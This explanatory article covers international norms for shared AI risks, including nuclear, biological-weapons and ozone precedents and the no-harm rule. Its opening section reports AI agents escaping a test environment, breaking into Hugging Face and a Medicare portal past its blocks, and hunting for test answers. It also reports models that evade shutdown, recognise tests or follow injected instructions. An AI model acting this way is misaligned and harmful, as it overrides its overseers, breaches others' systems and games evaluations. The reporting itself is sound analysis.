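# International cooperation and norms for shared AI risks

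## What makes an AI risk shared between states?

A shared AI risk is a danger from artificial intelligence (AI) that can harm people outside the country where a developer built or ran the system, so no state can remove it alone. Governments try to reduce such risks together through principles, agreements, warning channels and scientific bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts set up by the United Nations General Assembly, found in its *Preliminary Report* that companies in the United States and China develop almost all leading general-purpose models. The two countries also hold about 90% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters. Other countries largely depend on systems that foreign companies built and tested under foreign law.

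Many AI harms are not shared in this sense. If a welfare agency's software wrongly cuts off claimants, their own government runs the software and can switch it off. In two incidents in 2026, the affected organisations had no such control.

### The Hugging Face and Medicare breaches

In July 2026, AI agents being tested by OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American firm that hosts AI models and datasets. An AI agent is a program that plans and acts towards a goal with little human oversight, using tools such as a web browser. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software, and had relaxed some of their safeguards for the test. Nobody told the agents to leave the test environment, but according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they got out and searched other companies' systems for answers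 to the test. Nearly 700 agents took part, VOA reported, citing Reuters.

The main intrusion ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped it, and the company announced it on 16 July. OpenAI recognised the agents as its own on 20 July, told Hugging Face, and made its part public the next day. The agents had obtained login credentials and a limited amount of private data. OpenAI (2026) added in an update to its first statement that they had also used accounts on four other services. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had failed to act on several earlier signs. By OpenAI's account, one of its teams noticed in late May that agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission, but the people who handled a related outage in early July did not know how much this mattered.

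The Medicare breach happened earlier and took far longer to become public. On 18 June (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme, after the portal had blocked some of its requests. The agent reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, and Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor".

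Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructed the timeline from documents that the government later tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for cybersecurity tips from the public. Staff saw the email the next day, confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. On 19 September, the news reached the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute, one of several government bodies worldwide that test advanced models and study their risks. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public the following week.

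OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October, The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reported. He agreed that the breach might never have come to light without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, which also reported that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of such incidents. Kwon explained the warning's route by saying that staff had seen a technical problem and looked for technical counterparts. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* added that the company had reported a later hack to the state of New South Wales within 48 hours.

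Neither breach did grave damage, and the one at Hugging Face was largely a matter between two American companies. The Medicare case is the clearer example of a shared risk, because a foreign company's test reached a government server and the government did not notice. Disclosure laws also differed between jurisdictions. After OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki in another incident, Fortune (2026) pointed out that no American law required the company to disclose such events. The European Union's AI Act gives providers of the riskiest general-purpose models 15 days to report a serious incident, and two days for the most severe. Australia was still considering a reporting duty when Kwon testified.

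### How a risk crosses a border

Criminals and terrorists can use a model from almost anywhere. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reported that criminals already use AI to assist cyberattacks, and warned that more capable systems may let novices do harm in fields from fraud to biotechnology. The panel cited studies suggesting that AI is lowering the expertise needed for a biological attack, but it could not draw a confident conclusion about the size of the risk. Borders matter least when a developer publishes a model's weights, the trained numbers that make it work. Anyone can then download the model and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it. A lawful release in one country can therefore help someone in a second country attack a third.

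Accidents spread across borders because countries run the same software. The panel described how advanced models, within weeks of testing in spring 2026, found previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, including a 27-year-old flaw in a system with a reputation for security. An agent that exploits such a flaw by mistake could disrupt services in many countries at once. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, gave VOA the example of an accidental AI-driven attack that shuts down a hospital. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought unauthorised access by an agent, as in the Medicare case, would be a likely trigger for the incident channel that the United States and China agreed to set up in September 2026. Agents can also spread harm by following malicious instructions. In one set of tests that the panel cites, attackers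 hid instructions in material that coding agents were reading, and the agents ran malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts.

Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. The Hugging Face incident was a small and temporary case. For some days OpenAI did not know that its agents were loose, so it could not direct them. Once it noticed them, it ended the test runs and locked the main model away. A system that its developer could not stop would be a problem for every country whose networks it could reach, and most governments would have neither the model nor the expertise to study it.

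Rivalry makes the other dangers more likely. A competitor may catch up during an extra month of testing, so a company or government that would prefer to wait has reason to fear that others will not. The panel warned of a "race to the bottom" between corporations and between countries, and thought that rapid international action on shared standards could reduce the risk. The positions of the two leading powers make restraint hard to arrange. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former American security official, observed that the United States is ahead in AI but China is close enough to believe that it can catch up.

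### How far science can rule out catastrophe

The panel published its report on 1 July 2026, ten days before the main intrusion at Hugging Face. The Medicare breach had already happened, but OpenAI did not yet know about it. The panel wrote that there are "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents will obey their instructions, and that evidence of disobedience is accumulating. In the laboratory, systems have violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The panel concluded that the gap between fast-improving capabilities and the methods for managing them "may lead to catastrophic outcomes".

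Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the panel, went further in the United Nations press release (2026). He said that science currently cannot guarantee that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, whether on its own or through malicious users. This statement comes from him and not from the report, which represents a broad consensus among members who need not endorse every line. Neither statement gives a probability of catastrophe, and the lack of a guarantee is compatible with a very small risk as well as a large one.

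Part of the difficulty is that some models can now recognise when they are being tested, which makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour afterwards. Developers also design most of the safety tests for their own products, and government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share. The panel calls this an evidence dilemma, because governments need evidence before they act but may be too late by the time they have it. The problem is worse for shared risks, since most states lack the staff to assess a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) even if a developer handed it over.

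### Whose effort counts

Protection from a shared risk is a global public good. Nobody can shut a country out of the benefit, and one country's use of it leaves no less for the others. How much protection the world gets depends on how countries' efforts combine, a question the economist Jack Hirshleifer took up in *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983).

Sometimes the weakest effort decides. If five developers have a model that could help to build a weapon, and four guard it while the fifth publishes the weights, criminals will use the fifth. In other cases the best effort is enough. Nobody yet has a reliable method for keeping control of highly autonomous systems, and a laboratory that found one and published it would have found it for everybody. There are also goods to which every effort adds something, such as the public databases of AI incidents, or safety testing across the world's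 languages. (Models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data.)

Governments need different arrangements for best-effort and weakest-effort goods. A best-effort good needs somebody to pay for the work and share the result, which one rich state could do. A weakest-effort good needs every relevant state to take part, including those that are unwilling or lack the skills, so a careful state can benefit from helping a careless one.

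Many real risks mix these types. Suppose, for example, that five states run frontier AI projects, and that each project has a 2% chance per year of a serious escape, in which a system gets out of its developer's control and does damage abroad. If the chances are independent, the probability of a year without an escape is 0.98⁵, or about 0.904, so the states together face about a 9.6% chance of at least one escape each year.

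If four of them cut their own risk to 0.5% and the fifth does nothing, the joint risk falls to 1 − (0.995⁴ × 0.98), or about 4%, and half of that comes from the fifth. The four have achieved a good deal, because their efforts add up, but they cannot push the total below 2% even by making their own projects perfectly safe. If the fifth also cut its risk to 0.5%, the total would drop to about 2.5%. Over ten years, the chance of at least one escape would be 64% if none of them acted, 33% if four did and 22% if all five did.

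The same example shows why a state might choose to lag. Suppose an escape would cause 100 units of harm, spread evenly over the five states, and the safety work would cost each state the equivalent of 1 unit a year. A state that cuts its risk from 2% to 0.5% prevents 1.5 units of expected harm, but only 0.3 of those units would have fallen on its own people. If it acts alone, it spends 1 unit to avoid 0.3. If all five act, each spends 1 unit and avoids 1.5, so they all gain from an agreement. But a state would gain more if the other four kept the agreement and it did not, since it would avoid 1.2 units of harm and spend nothing.

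Real risks would be less tidy. Developers use similar methods and the same software, so escapes could happen close together, and haste in one state may raise the danger in others. Nobody knows the true percentages, but the incentive to lag does not depend on them. A state has this incentive whenever safety costs it more than the harm prevented at home but less than the harm prevented worldwide.

### Norms, soft law and frames

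States have few binding rules for closing that gap. Much of what they have agreed on AI is soft law, meaning declarations, principles and pledges that don't legally bind them. The reporting deadlines in the EU's AI Act, by contrast, are hard law.

Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink's *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998) defines a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity. Between states, this means a shared expectation of how a state should behave. The Medicare affair shows such an expectation at an early stage, although one of the parties was a company. Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken too long to tell his government. Kwon agreed, and said the company would in future give notice even if it had only partial information. Both men accepted a standard of prompt warning before Australia had made it a legal duty.

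How people describe the problem affects which norms seem reasonable. Robert Entman, a communication scholar, argued in *Framing* (1993) that framing means selecting some aspects of reality and making them more prominent, in a way that promotes a definition of the problem, a cause, a moral judgement and a remedy. Three frames are common in the debate on shared AI risk.

| Frame | The danger | Who is responsible | The remedy |
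|---|---|---|---|
| Stewardship | Harm that can fall on any country, including those that build no AI | All states jointly, for others as well as themselves | Common standards, prompt warnings, help for states with less capacity |
| Competition | A rival that gets ahead | Each government, for its own country's lead | Faster development, limits on the rival's access to technology |
| Deterrence | A dangerous project in another state | The state that pursues the project | A credible threat of retaliation or sabotage |

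People can draw opposite lessons from the same event, depending on the frame they use. When the Security Council discussed AI on 23 September 2026, Bengio expressed the stewardship frame by telling its members that they faced a threat "that none can contain alone". The Business Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reported that Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the same meeting that his company had used a Chinese model to defend itself because comparable American tools carried more restrictions. An official who thinks in terms of competition could conclude that American products are losing ground, while a steward would see a reason to make sure that defenders in every country have good tools. Deterrence fits the incident poorly because no government had chosen to attack, so there was no decision for a threat to change.

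## How did states share responsibility for dangerous technologies before AI?

Long before AI, governments had to manage technologies that could harm people far from the country that made them, including nuclear energy, biological weapons and ozone-destroying chemicals. In each case, they negotiated over who should accept limits and who should pay. The ozone agreement worked, and the nuclear agreements partly worked after an ambitious first attempt failed. The ban on biological weapons did not stop the Soviet Union, one of its sponsors, from running the largest germ-weapons programme in history.

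### The plan to take the atom out of national hands

In August 1945 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and many of the scientists who had built them expected an arms race. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr had already urged Churchill and Roosevelt to open talks with the Soviet Union about controlling the technology jointly. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) studied the attempts that followed. They argue that proposals that would normally have sounded naive were taken seriously because the bomb was so frightening and the war had discredited ordinary politics.

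The United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission in January 1946. To prepare the American position, Secretary of State James Byrnes appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson. A board of consultants did most of the work. Its members included David Lilienthal, former head of a public power company, and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos. The result was the State Department's *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report. The report was offered as "a place to begin", not as a final plan.

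The consultants doubted that inspection alone could work. A reactor that produces electricity also produces plutonium, so inspectors at a national plant would have to guess what its owner meant to do with the output. They proposed to move the dangerous work to an international body instead:

1. An Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations would own the world's uranium and thorium, and would run the mines, the refineries and every plant that could make bomb material.
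2. States would close their own dangerous facilities. They could keep research and power stations, using fuel that the authority supplied, and the authority would license and inspect them.
3. The authority would do its own research, including research on weapons. Without it, Los Alamos National Laboratory explains in its history of the report, the staff would not know enough to recognise a new threat.
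4. The authority would spread its plants over several countries, so that no state would hold them all if the arrangement collapsed.
5. The United States would hand over its information and facilities in stages, and its bombs at the end.

International ownership would have made cheating easy to define. A state with its own enrichment plant would be breaking the rules, whatever it said the plant was for. But the consultants wrongly assumed that the authority could "denature" fuel so that nobody could make a bomb from it.

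President Harry Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for other people's work and changed the plan. On 14 June 1946, he told the United Nations commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams 2005, Carnegie Endowment). This was stewardship in the previous section's sense, because Baruch described a common danger that every state had a duty to remove.

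The details of Baruch's plan were harder on Moscow than his speech suggested. He wanted swift and certain punishment for violators, possibly including atomic attack, and he wanted to end the power of the Security Council's five permanent members to veto decisions on atomic matters. He left more of the mining and refining to private companies. He also wanted Soviet uranium surveyed before the United States gave up anything of comparable value.

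Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered with a plan that reversed the order. All states would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months. Each state would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would stay. The plan would have disarmed the United States almost at once and left it no dependable way to tell whether the Soviet Union was building a bomb.

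### Why the talks failed

Ten states voted for the American plan in December 1946, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everybody understood as a veto. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The American and Soviet stockpiles together grew from fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

Much of the argument was about the veto, which probably mattered little. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, pointed out that if a state broke the treaty, the others could respond however they thought necessary, up to declaring war, and a veto would not stop them. The order of the steps in Baruch's plan mattered more. Wallace compared the Soviet Union to a player with only two cards, which were American ignorance of its research and of its uranium. Baruch was asking it to reveal both before the United States decided whether to continue.

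Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that more skilful diplomacy would have saved the plan. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have shown it which Soviet sites to bomb, and Stalin would not accept foreign inspectors in any case. He had committed himself to a Soviet bomb after Hiroshima. American support was weak too. Many officials valued the bomb as a counterweight to the large Soviet army and expected to keep their lead for years, because they thought Soviet industry was backward and short of good uranium. By mid-1946 both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda.

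Zaidi and Dafoe caution that this is a single case and that historians know much less about the Soviet side than the American one. It is good evidence of how talks break down when one side is ahead and each fears giving something up first, but we can learn little from it about whether international ownership would work, because nobody has ever tried that with a weapon.

### The bargain that replaced it

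In 1957, states founded the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which helps countries use nuclear technology peacefully and checks that they do not divert material to weapons. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) took effect in 1970. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. All other members promise to accept IAEA inspections and never to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, they have a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

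*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports Boudreaux and colleagues' explanation of why the superpowers agreed to this treaty when they could not agree in 1946. Moscow had seen the Baruch Plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. By the late 1960s, each side could destroy the other, neither expected to escape that position, and both wanted to keep other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. The treaty's heaviest demands fell on states without nuclear weapons, and it required the superpowers to do little that they did not already want to do.

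In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons within a decade or so. Nine have them today, with 12,241 warheads between them in January 2025, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is only part of the reason so few countries have them, since American promises of protection also gave countries such as West Germany and Japan less reason to build their own. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Iraq stayed in but violated the treaty by hiding a nuclear programme. The IAEA was inspecting the sites Iraq had declared, and inspectors uncovered the hidden programme only after the 1991 Gulf War. The agency then asked states for wider access, which they can refuse.

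The disarmament part of the bargain has gone badly. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026. In May, the NPT's members failed to agree on a final document at their third review conference in a row. They last agreed on one in 2010 (Jiji Press, *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document*, 2026). Jiji Press attributed the failure to disagreement over disarmament, while Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blamed a deadlock over Iran. The NPT remains in force, but Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, found members still divided in November over all three parts of the bargain.

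### Warnings between rivals

The superpowers had more success with narrower agreements that left their weapons alone and dealt with accidents and misunderstandings.

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 showed how much depended on quick messages between leaders. In a *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963), the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct line, known as the hotline, "for use in time of emergency". It carried text rather than speech, over a cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio link through Tangier as a backup. Each government had to keep its end working and deliver messages promptly to its leader.

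Neither government was obliged to use the hotline in any particular situation, and each could decide what its messages contained. The United States had argued in 1962 that listing the situations in advance was neither necessary nor desirable, and gave as an example a military crisis moving too fast for normal diplomacy. Kennedy (1963) called the hotline a first step to reduce the risk of war "by accident or miscalculation". Washington used it during the 1967 Arab-Israeli war to keep Moscow from misreading American ship movements in the Mediterranean, and it was used again during the 1973 war. The two governments had modernised it three times by 1988.

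The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea agreement in 1972, after their warships had been bumping into each other and their aircraft had been making mock attacks. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the agreement prohibited simulated attacks and required ships watching the other fleet to keep a safe distance. Each navy generally had to give three to five days' notice of any planned action that could endanger ships or aircraft. The navies reported incidents through the naval attachés in the two capitals and met every year to review them. According to Smith's *Incidents‐at‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, naval staffs settled the text in two nine-day sessions, away from political attention.

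In 1980, a few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the US Navy complained that Soviet ships and aircraft had broken the rules of the Incidents at Sea agreement six times in eight days around one American ship, the *Harlan County*. The navy's chief considered postponing the agreement's annual review. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) describes how a Pentagon legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, argued against this because the review was the place to seek redress for violations, and a delay might let Moscow claim that the agreement was void. The Americans went to Moscow, skipped the lavish parties and raised the complaints.

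John Lehman, secretary of the navy under President Ronald Reagan, said in 1983 that when the Americans brought up a pattern of harassment at a review, "those practices stopped". The Americans had also changed how their own aircraft approached Soviet bombers. In 1985 he said that incidents had become far rarer than in the 1960s and early 1970s. Lehman's own department ran the arrangement he was praising, but he served in an administration that distrusted agreements with Moscow. Other governments copied the model. The European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union* lists twelve NATO members with such an agreement.

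The third arrangement followed the explosion of a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government told neighbouring countries nothing until Swedish instruments had detected the fallout two days later. By September, states had adopted the *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (published by the Centre for International Law).

A state must give notice when an accident involving a listed facility or activity releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the release has crossed or may cross a border in a way that could affect another state's safety. The list includes reactors, fuel plants, waste sites and transport. Notice is voluntary for any other nuclear accident, such as one involving a weapon.

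The duty has two parts. The state must notify the countries that may be affected, and the IAEA, "forthwith", giving the nature of the accident, its time and, where appropriate, its exact location. It must then promptly supply whatever it knows about eight matters:

- the time, place and nature of the accident
- the facility or activity involved
- the known or presumed cause, and how the accident is likely to develop
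- the make-up and quantity of the release
- the weather, present and forecast
- the results of environmental monitoring
- protective measures outside the site
- how the release will probably behave over time

States must send updates as the emergency develops, and each must name an office that can send and receive warnings at any hour. OpenAI and Services Australia had no such arrangement in the Medicare case.

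The convention has obvious gaps. The state that had the accident decides whether it could affect other countries. There is no penalty for failing to report, and a state may refuse binding settlement of disputes when it joins. Even so, the convention turned a general expectation of prompt warning into a specific duty that sets out what a state must report, so officials can prepare for it.

### A ban that nobody checked

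Biological weapons seemed easier to give up. President Richard Nixon renounced them for the United States in 1969. His government considered them unreliable and already had nuclear weapons to deter attack. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, describes their use as "repugnant to the conscience of mankind". Members may not develop, produce or stockpile germs and toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification.

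The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of a violation can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union also rejected inspections on its territory, as it had in 1946. Inspection would have been difficult anyway, because a laboratory that makes vaccines needs much the same equipment as one that makes weapons, and a small sample can be grown into a large stock within weeks.

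The Soviet Union was one of the three governments that kept the official copies of the Biological Weapons Convention, but it expanded its own weapons programme soon after signing and hid much of it inside a supposedly civilian organisation, Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. When the United States asked for an explanation, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the military cause of the Sverdlovsk outbreak in 1992.

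Negotiators spent years on an inspection system in the 1990s. The United States rejected their draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would miss cheats and could expose commercial and defence secrets. The ban has still had some effect, since no government now claims a right to biological weapons. But Sverdlovsk shows how long a determined state could break it without being punished.

### Chemicals with a substitute

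Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were useful, cheap chemicals for refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the high-altitude ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers disputed the science for years. In 1985 British researchers reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, and two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol. Its first version required countries to cut CFC use by only about half by the end of the century. As the evidence grew stronger and substitutes improved, governments brought the deadline forward, and richer countries ended almost all production by 1996.

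Three provisions of the Montreal Protocol encouraged countries to join. Members stopped trading in ozone-depleting chemicals with non-members, and later in some products that contained them, so a country that stayed out would lose markets and supplies. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person a year got ten extra years to comply. From 1990, richer members paid into a fund that covered developing countries' additional costs of switching to substitutes.

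The five-state example in the previous section shows why such terms matter. A state that did the safety work alone ended up 0.7 units worse off. It would have been better off acting if refusing meant losing trade worth more than 0.7 units, or if the other four paid it more than that to act. They could have afforded the payment, because the state's work saved them 1.2 units between them. The protocol used both trade restrictions and payments.

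All members of the United Nations had ratified the Montreal Protocol by 2009, and they have cut their use of the ozone-depleting chemicals it controls by about 99%. Scientists expect the ozone layer to recover to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world, and around 2066 over Antarctica. The protocol also survived a serious case of cheating. In 2018 researchers reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising, and others traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell after the Chinese authorities took action.

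Ozone depletion was in some ways an easy problem. American officials estimated that phasing out the chemicals responsible would benefit the United States far more than it cost, even if no other country took part. The United States, the most important producer, therefore had little reason to delay.

### Which conditions carry over to AI

Four conditions help to explain the different results.

| Condition | Atomic bomb, 1946 | Biological weapons, 1972 | Ozone, 1987 |
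|---|---|---|---|
| Visible harm | Two destroyed cities | Little that the public had seen | Measured loss over Antarctica |
| Available substitutes | None with the same military value | Nuclear weapons, for states that had them | Other chemicals, at moderate cost |
| Few producers | One state with bombs | Many capable laboratories | A small number of chemical companies |
| A means of checking | Only through intrusive inspection | None agreed | Trade records and air samples |

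These conditions do not guarantee success. In 1946 the harm was obvious and there was only one producer, yet the talks collapsed because neither side would take the first risk. Some writers think comparisons with nuclear weapons are of little use for AI because it is a general-purpose technology. Hatz, who reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history, replies that a comparison is still useful if it shows that a policy would not transfer to AI, and why.

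AI has caused little visible harm so far. The Hugging Face and Medicare breaches left no damage that people could see on the news. Zaidi and Dafoe observed in 2021 that AI's accident risks were subtler than those of nuclear weapons and depended more on theory. As incidents accumulate, the case for these risks depends less on theory. But counting on a larger accident to bring governments together would be a mistake, because the most serious loss of control might leave them no chance to act on what they learned.

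Frontier AI models have no substitute comparable to the coolants that replaced CFCs, so a country that gave up the most capable systems would also give up economic and military advantages. Zaidi and Dafoe add that additional nuclear weapons are worth much less once a state can retaliate after any attack, but they could see no similar plateau for AI. Some dangerous practices do have substitutes. A developer can offer a model through its own servers instead of publishing the weights, or run risky tests on computers that cannot reach the internet. Agreements about such practices resemble the ozone case more closely than a ban on advanced AI would.

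Leading AI models come mostly from two countries, and the specialised chips they need come from a concentrated supply chain, which could make AI easier to control. Several proposals in Hatz's review would therefore control chips much as the nuclear powers control uranium and plutonium. Critics object that a few advanced states would decide what everyone else may have, as under the NPT. The concentration also may not last. Once somebody publishes a capable model, its users are as hard to count as biological laboratories. Keeping models secret may not stop them from spreading either, since Soviet spies got into even the secret wartime bomb project.

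Checking is the hardest of the four to judge. Large data centres are difficult to hide, but it is hard to tell from outside what their computers are doing. An inspector who could find out might also learn commercial or military secrets, which was the obstacle in 1946 and 2001. A later section covers the methods of checking.

A duty to warn avoids that obstacle because it needs no inspectors, but whoever caused an accident can more safely stay silent if nobody else can detect it. Sweden could measure the fallout from Chernobyl, but Services Australia had no equivalent way to detect the Medicare breach and learned of it from an OpenAI email. An AI version of the 1986 convention would therefore depend on developers who monitor their own systems closely and on governments that can make them report what they find.

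## What does it mean to treat AI risk as a matter of stewardship?

A steward looks after something on behalf of others. Treating AI risk as a matter of stewardship means holding that states have a joint duty to manage a danger none can contain alone, and that they owe this duty to other peoples and later generations as well as to their own citizens. Self-interest would justify some of the same policies. For example, a government might test a powerful model because an escape could hurt its own people, but a steward would insist on the test even if all the harm would fall on people abroad or not yet born.

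Lawyers, economists and diplomats have all argued for such a duty, though they do not always mean the same thing by it.

### The duty not to harm other countries

The legal argument starts with a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, whose fumes damaged crops and forests across the border in Washington State. A private company owned the smelter, but Canada agreed to arbitration and paid compensation. In 1941 the tribunal held that no state may use its territory, or permit others to use it, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state. *Due Diligence Obligations and Transboundary Environmental Harm* quotes the ruling, which required harm of "serious consequence" and "clear and convincing" evidence. In 1972 governments stated the idea more generally in Principle 21 of the Stockholm Declaration, a United Nations text on the environment. A state may exploit its own resources, but it must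 ensure that activities under its jurisdiction or control do not damage the environment of other states, or of areas beyond any state's territory. Lawyers call this the no-harm rule.

The argument for extending states' duty to prevent cross-border environmental harm to AI relies on a case that did not involve pollution. In 1946, two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, and 44 sailors died. The International Court of Justice, the main court of the United Nations, decided that Albania must have known about the mines and should have warned the ships. It held in 1949 that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used against the rights of other states. The court later derived the environmental duty from this wider principle, which could apply to a data centre as well as a smelter.

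Costa Rica has argued that the duty extends beyond the natural environment to non-physical harm done through information technology, such as disinformation campaigns. Many governments have been more cautious, treating a similar duty as a voluntary norm in United Nations talks on cyberspace. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally*, an article from the non-profit Partnership on AI, claims only that international law "arguably" obliges states to take care over AI agents that companies develop and deploy on their territory.

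### What due diligence would involve

The no-harm rule requires due diligence, meaning that a state must take reasonable steps to prevent serious harm to its neighbours, but it does not make the state liable for all harm that occurs. In the *Pulp Mills* case, Argentina complained about two mills that Uruguay had authorised on the river between them. The court held in 2010 that a state must "use all the means at its disposal" to keep activities on its territory from causing significant environmental damage to another state. It found that Uruguay had broken a treaty duty to give notice before authorising the mills. But it did not find that the one working mill had polluted the river unlawfully, and the mill stayed open.

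The International Court of Justice (2025) set out the elements of due diligence more fully in an advisory opinion on climate change. For AI they might look like this:

- The state adopts suitable rules and enforces them vigilantly, which means having legal power over developers and officials who can use it.
- Somebody assesses the risk in advance, for example by testing a model for dangerous abilities before its release and before risky internal trials.
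- Officials keep up with the science and with international standards. They would change the required tests once they learned that models can recognise a test.
- The state notifies and consults other countries where appropriate. In the Medicare case, Australia might then have heard much sooner, from Washington or from OpenAI under an American reporting rule.

How much a state must do depends on its knowledge of the risk, its capacity to act, its control over the source, and the likelihood and severity of the harm (Besson, 2023, *Due Diligence in International Law*). The first three factors would give the United States and China a heavier duty than almost any other state. A state's knowledge of a risk also grows over time. After the Hugging Face and Medicare breaches, no American official can plausibly claim that nobody knew an agent might leave its test environment.

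The court called the standard for climate change "stringent" partly because the risk is "indisputably established". Scientists have not established the risk of an AI catastrophe to that degree, so the same reasoning would not support an equally strict standard for it. The reasoning applies better to AI agents that break into foreign computers, because that has already happened.

Two other parts of the opinion come closer to stewardship in the full sense. The court treated cooperation on the environment as a duty in its own right, because uncoordinated efforts may achieve little. As Gilbert + Tobin's *A landmark climate verdict* explains, the court also held that states owe their climate duties to the international community as a whole, so a country may object to a breach even if it has not suffered special harm.

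When discussing later generations, the court described people now alive as "trustees of humanity". Governments must weigh the interests of later generations when they carry out their existing legal duties, but the idea creates no separate duty. For AI, it would matter most in irreversible decisions, such as publishing the weights of a dangerous model. The opinion was unanimous, but *Climate justice* (2025) points out that it is not legally binding.

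### Heritage, concern and unequal shares

Three further ideas from international law describe how states might share a burden or a benefit. The most ambitious is common heritage. Under the 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea, the minerals of the deep seabed are the common heritage of mankind. No state may claim them, and an international authority controls mining and must share the proceeds. An equivalent for AI would be an international body that owns the leading models or the computers that run them, similar to the Atomic Development Authority that American officials proposed in 1946. But nobody owned the seabed when states made that rule, whereas companies already own the models and governments regard them as strategic assets. Common heritage might better suit scientific knowledge about AI, or datasets that countries build together.

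Common concern is a less demanding principle. In 1988, the United Nations General Assembly described climate change as a "common concern of mankind". Under this principle, each country keeps its power stations but cannot dismiss questions about their emissions as interference in its affairs. If states accepted loss of control over AI as a common concern, they would keep their companies and models but would have to answer other countries' questions about testing and accidents.

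Under the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities, every state shares the duty, but what each must do depends on how much it contributed to the problem and how much it can do about it. In the climate opinion, the court placed rich countries with large past emissions at one end of the range and the least developed countries at the other. Between them are countries that have grown much richer since 1992 and now emit a great deal. For AI, the United States and China would do most of the testing and reporting and pay much of the cost. A country with no frontier developer might only have to secure its own networks and name an office to receive warnings, with help if it needed it.

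Assigning responsibility by past contributions does not carry over well from climate change to AI. Carbon dioxide emitted decades ago still warms the planet, but a model that its developer has deleted endangers nobody unless copies are in circulation. Present capability and control are a better basis for deciding who is responsible for what.

### Where the law fits badly

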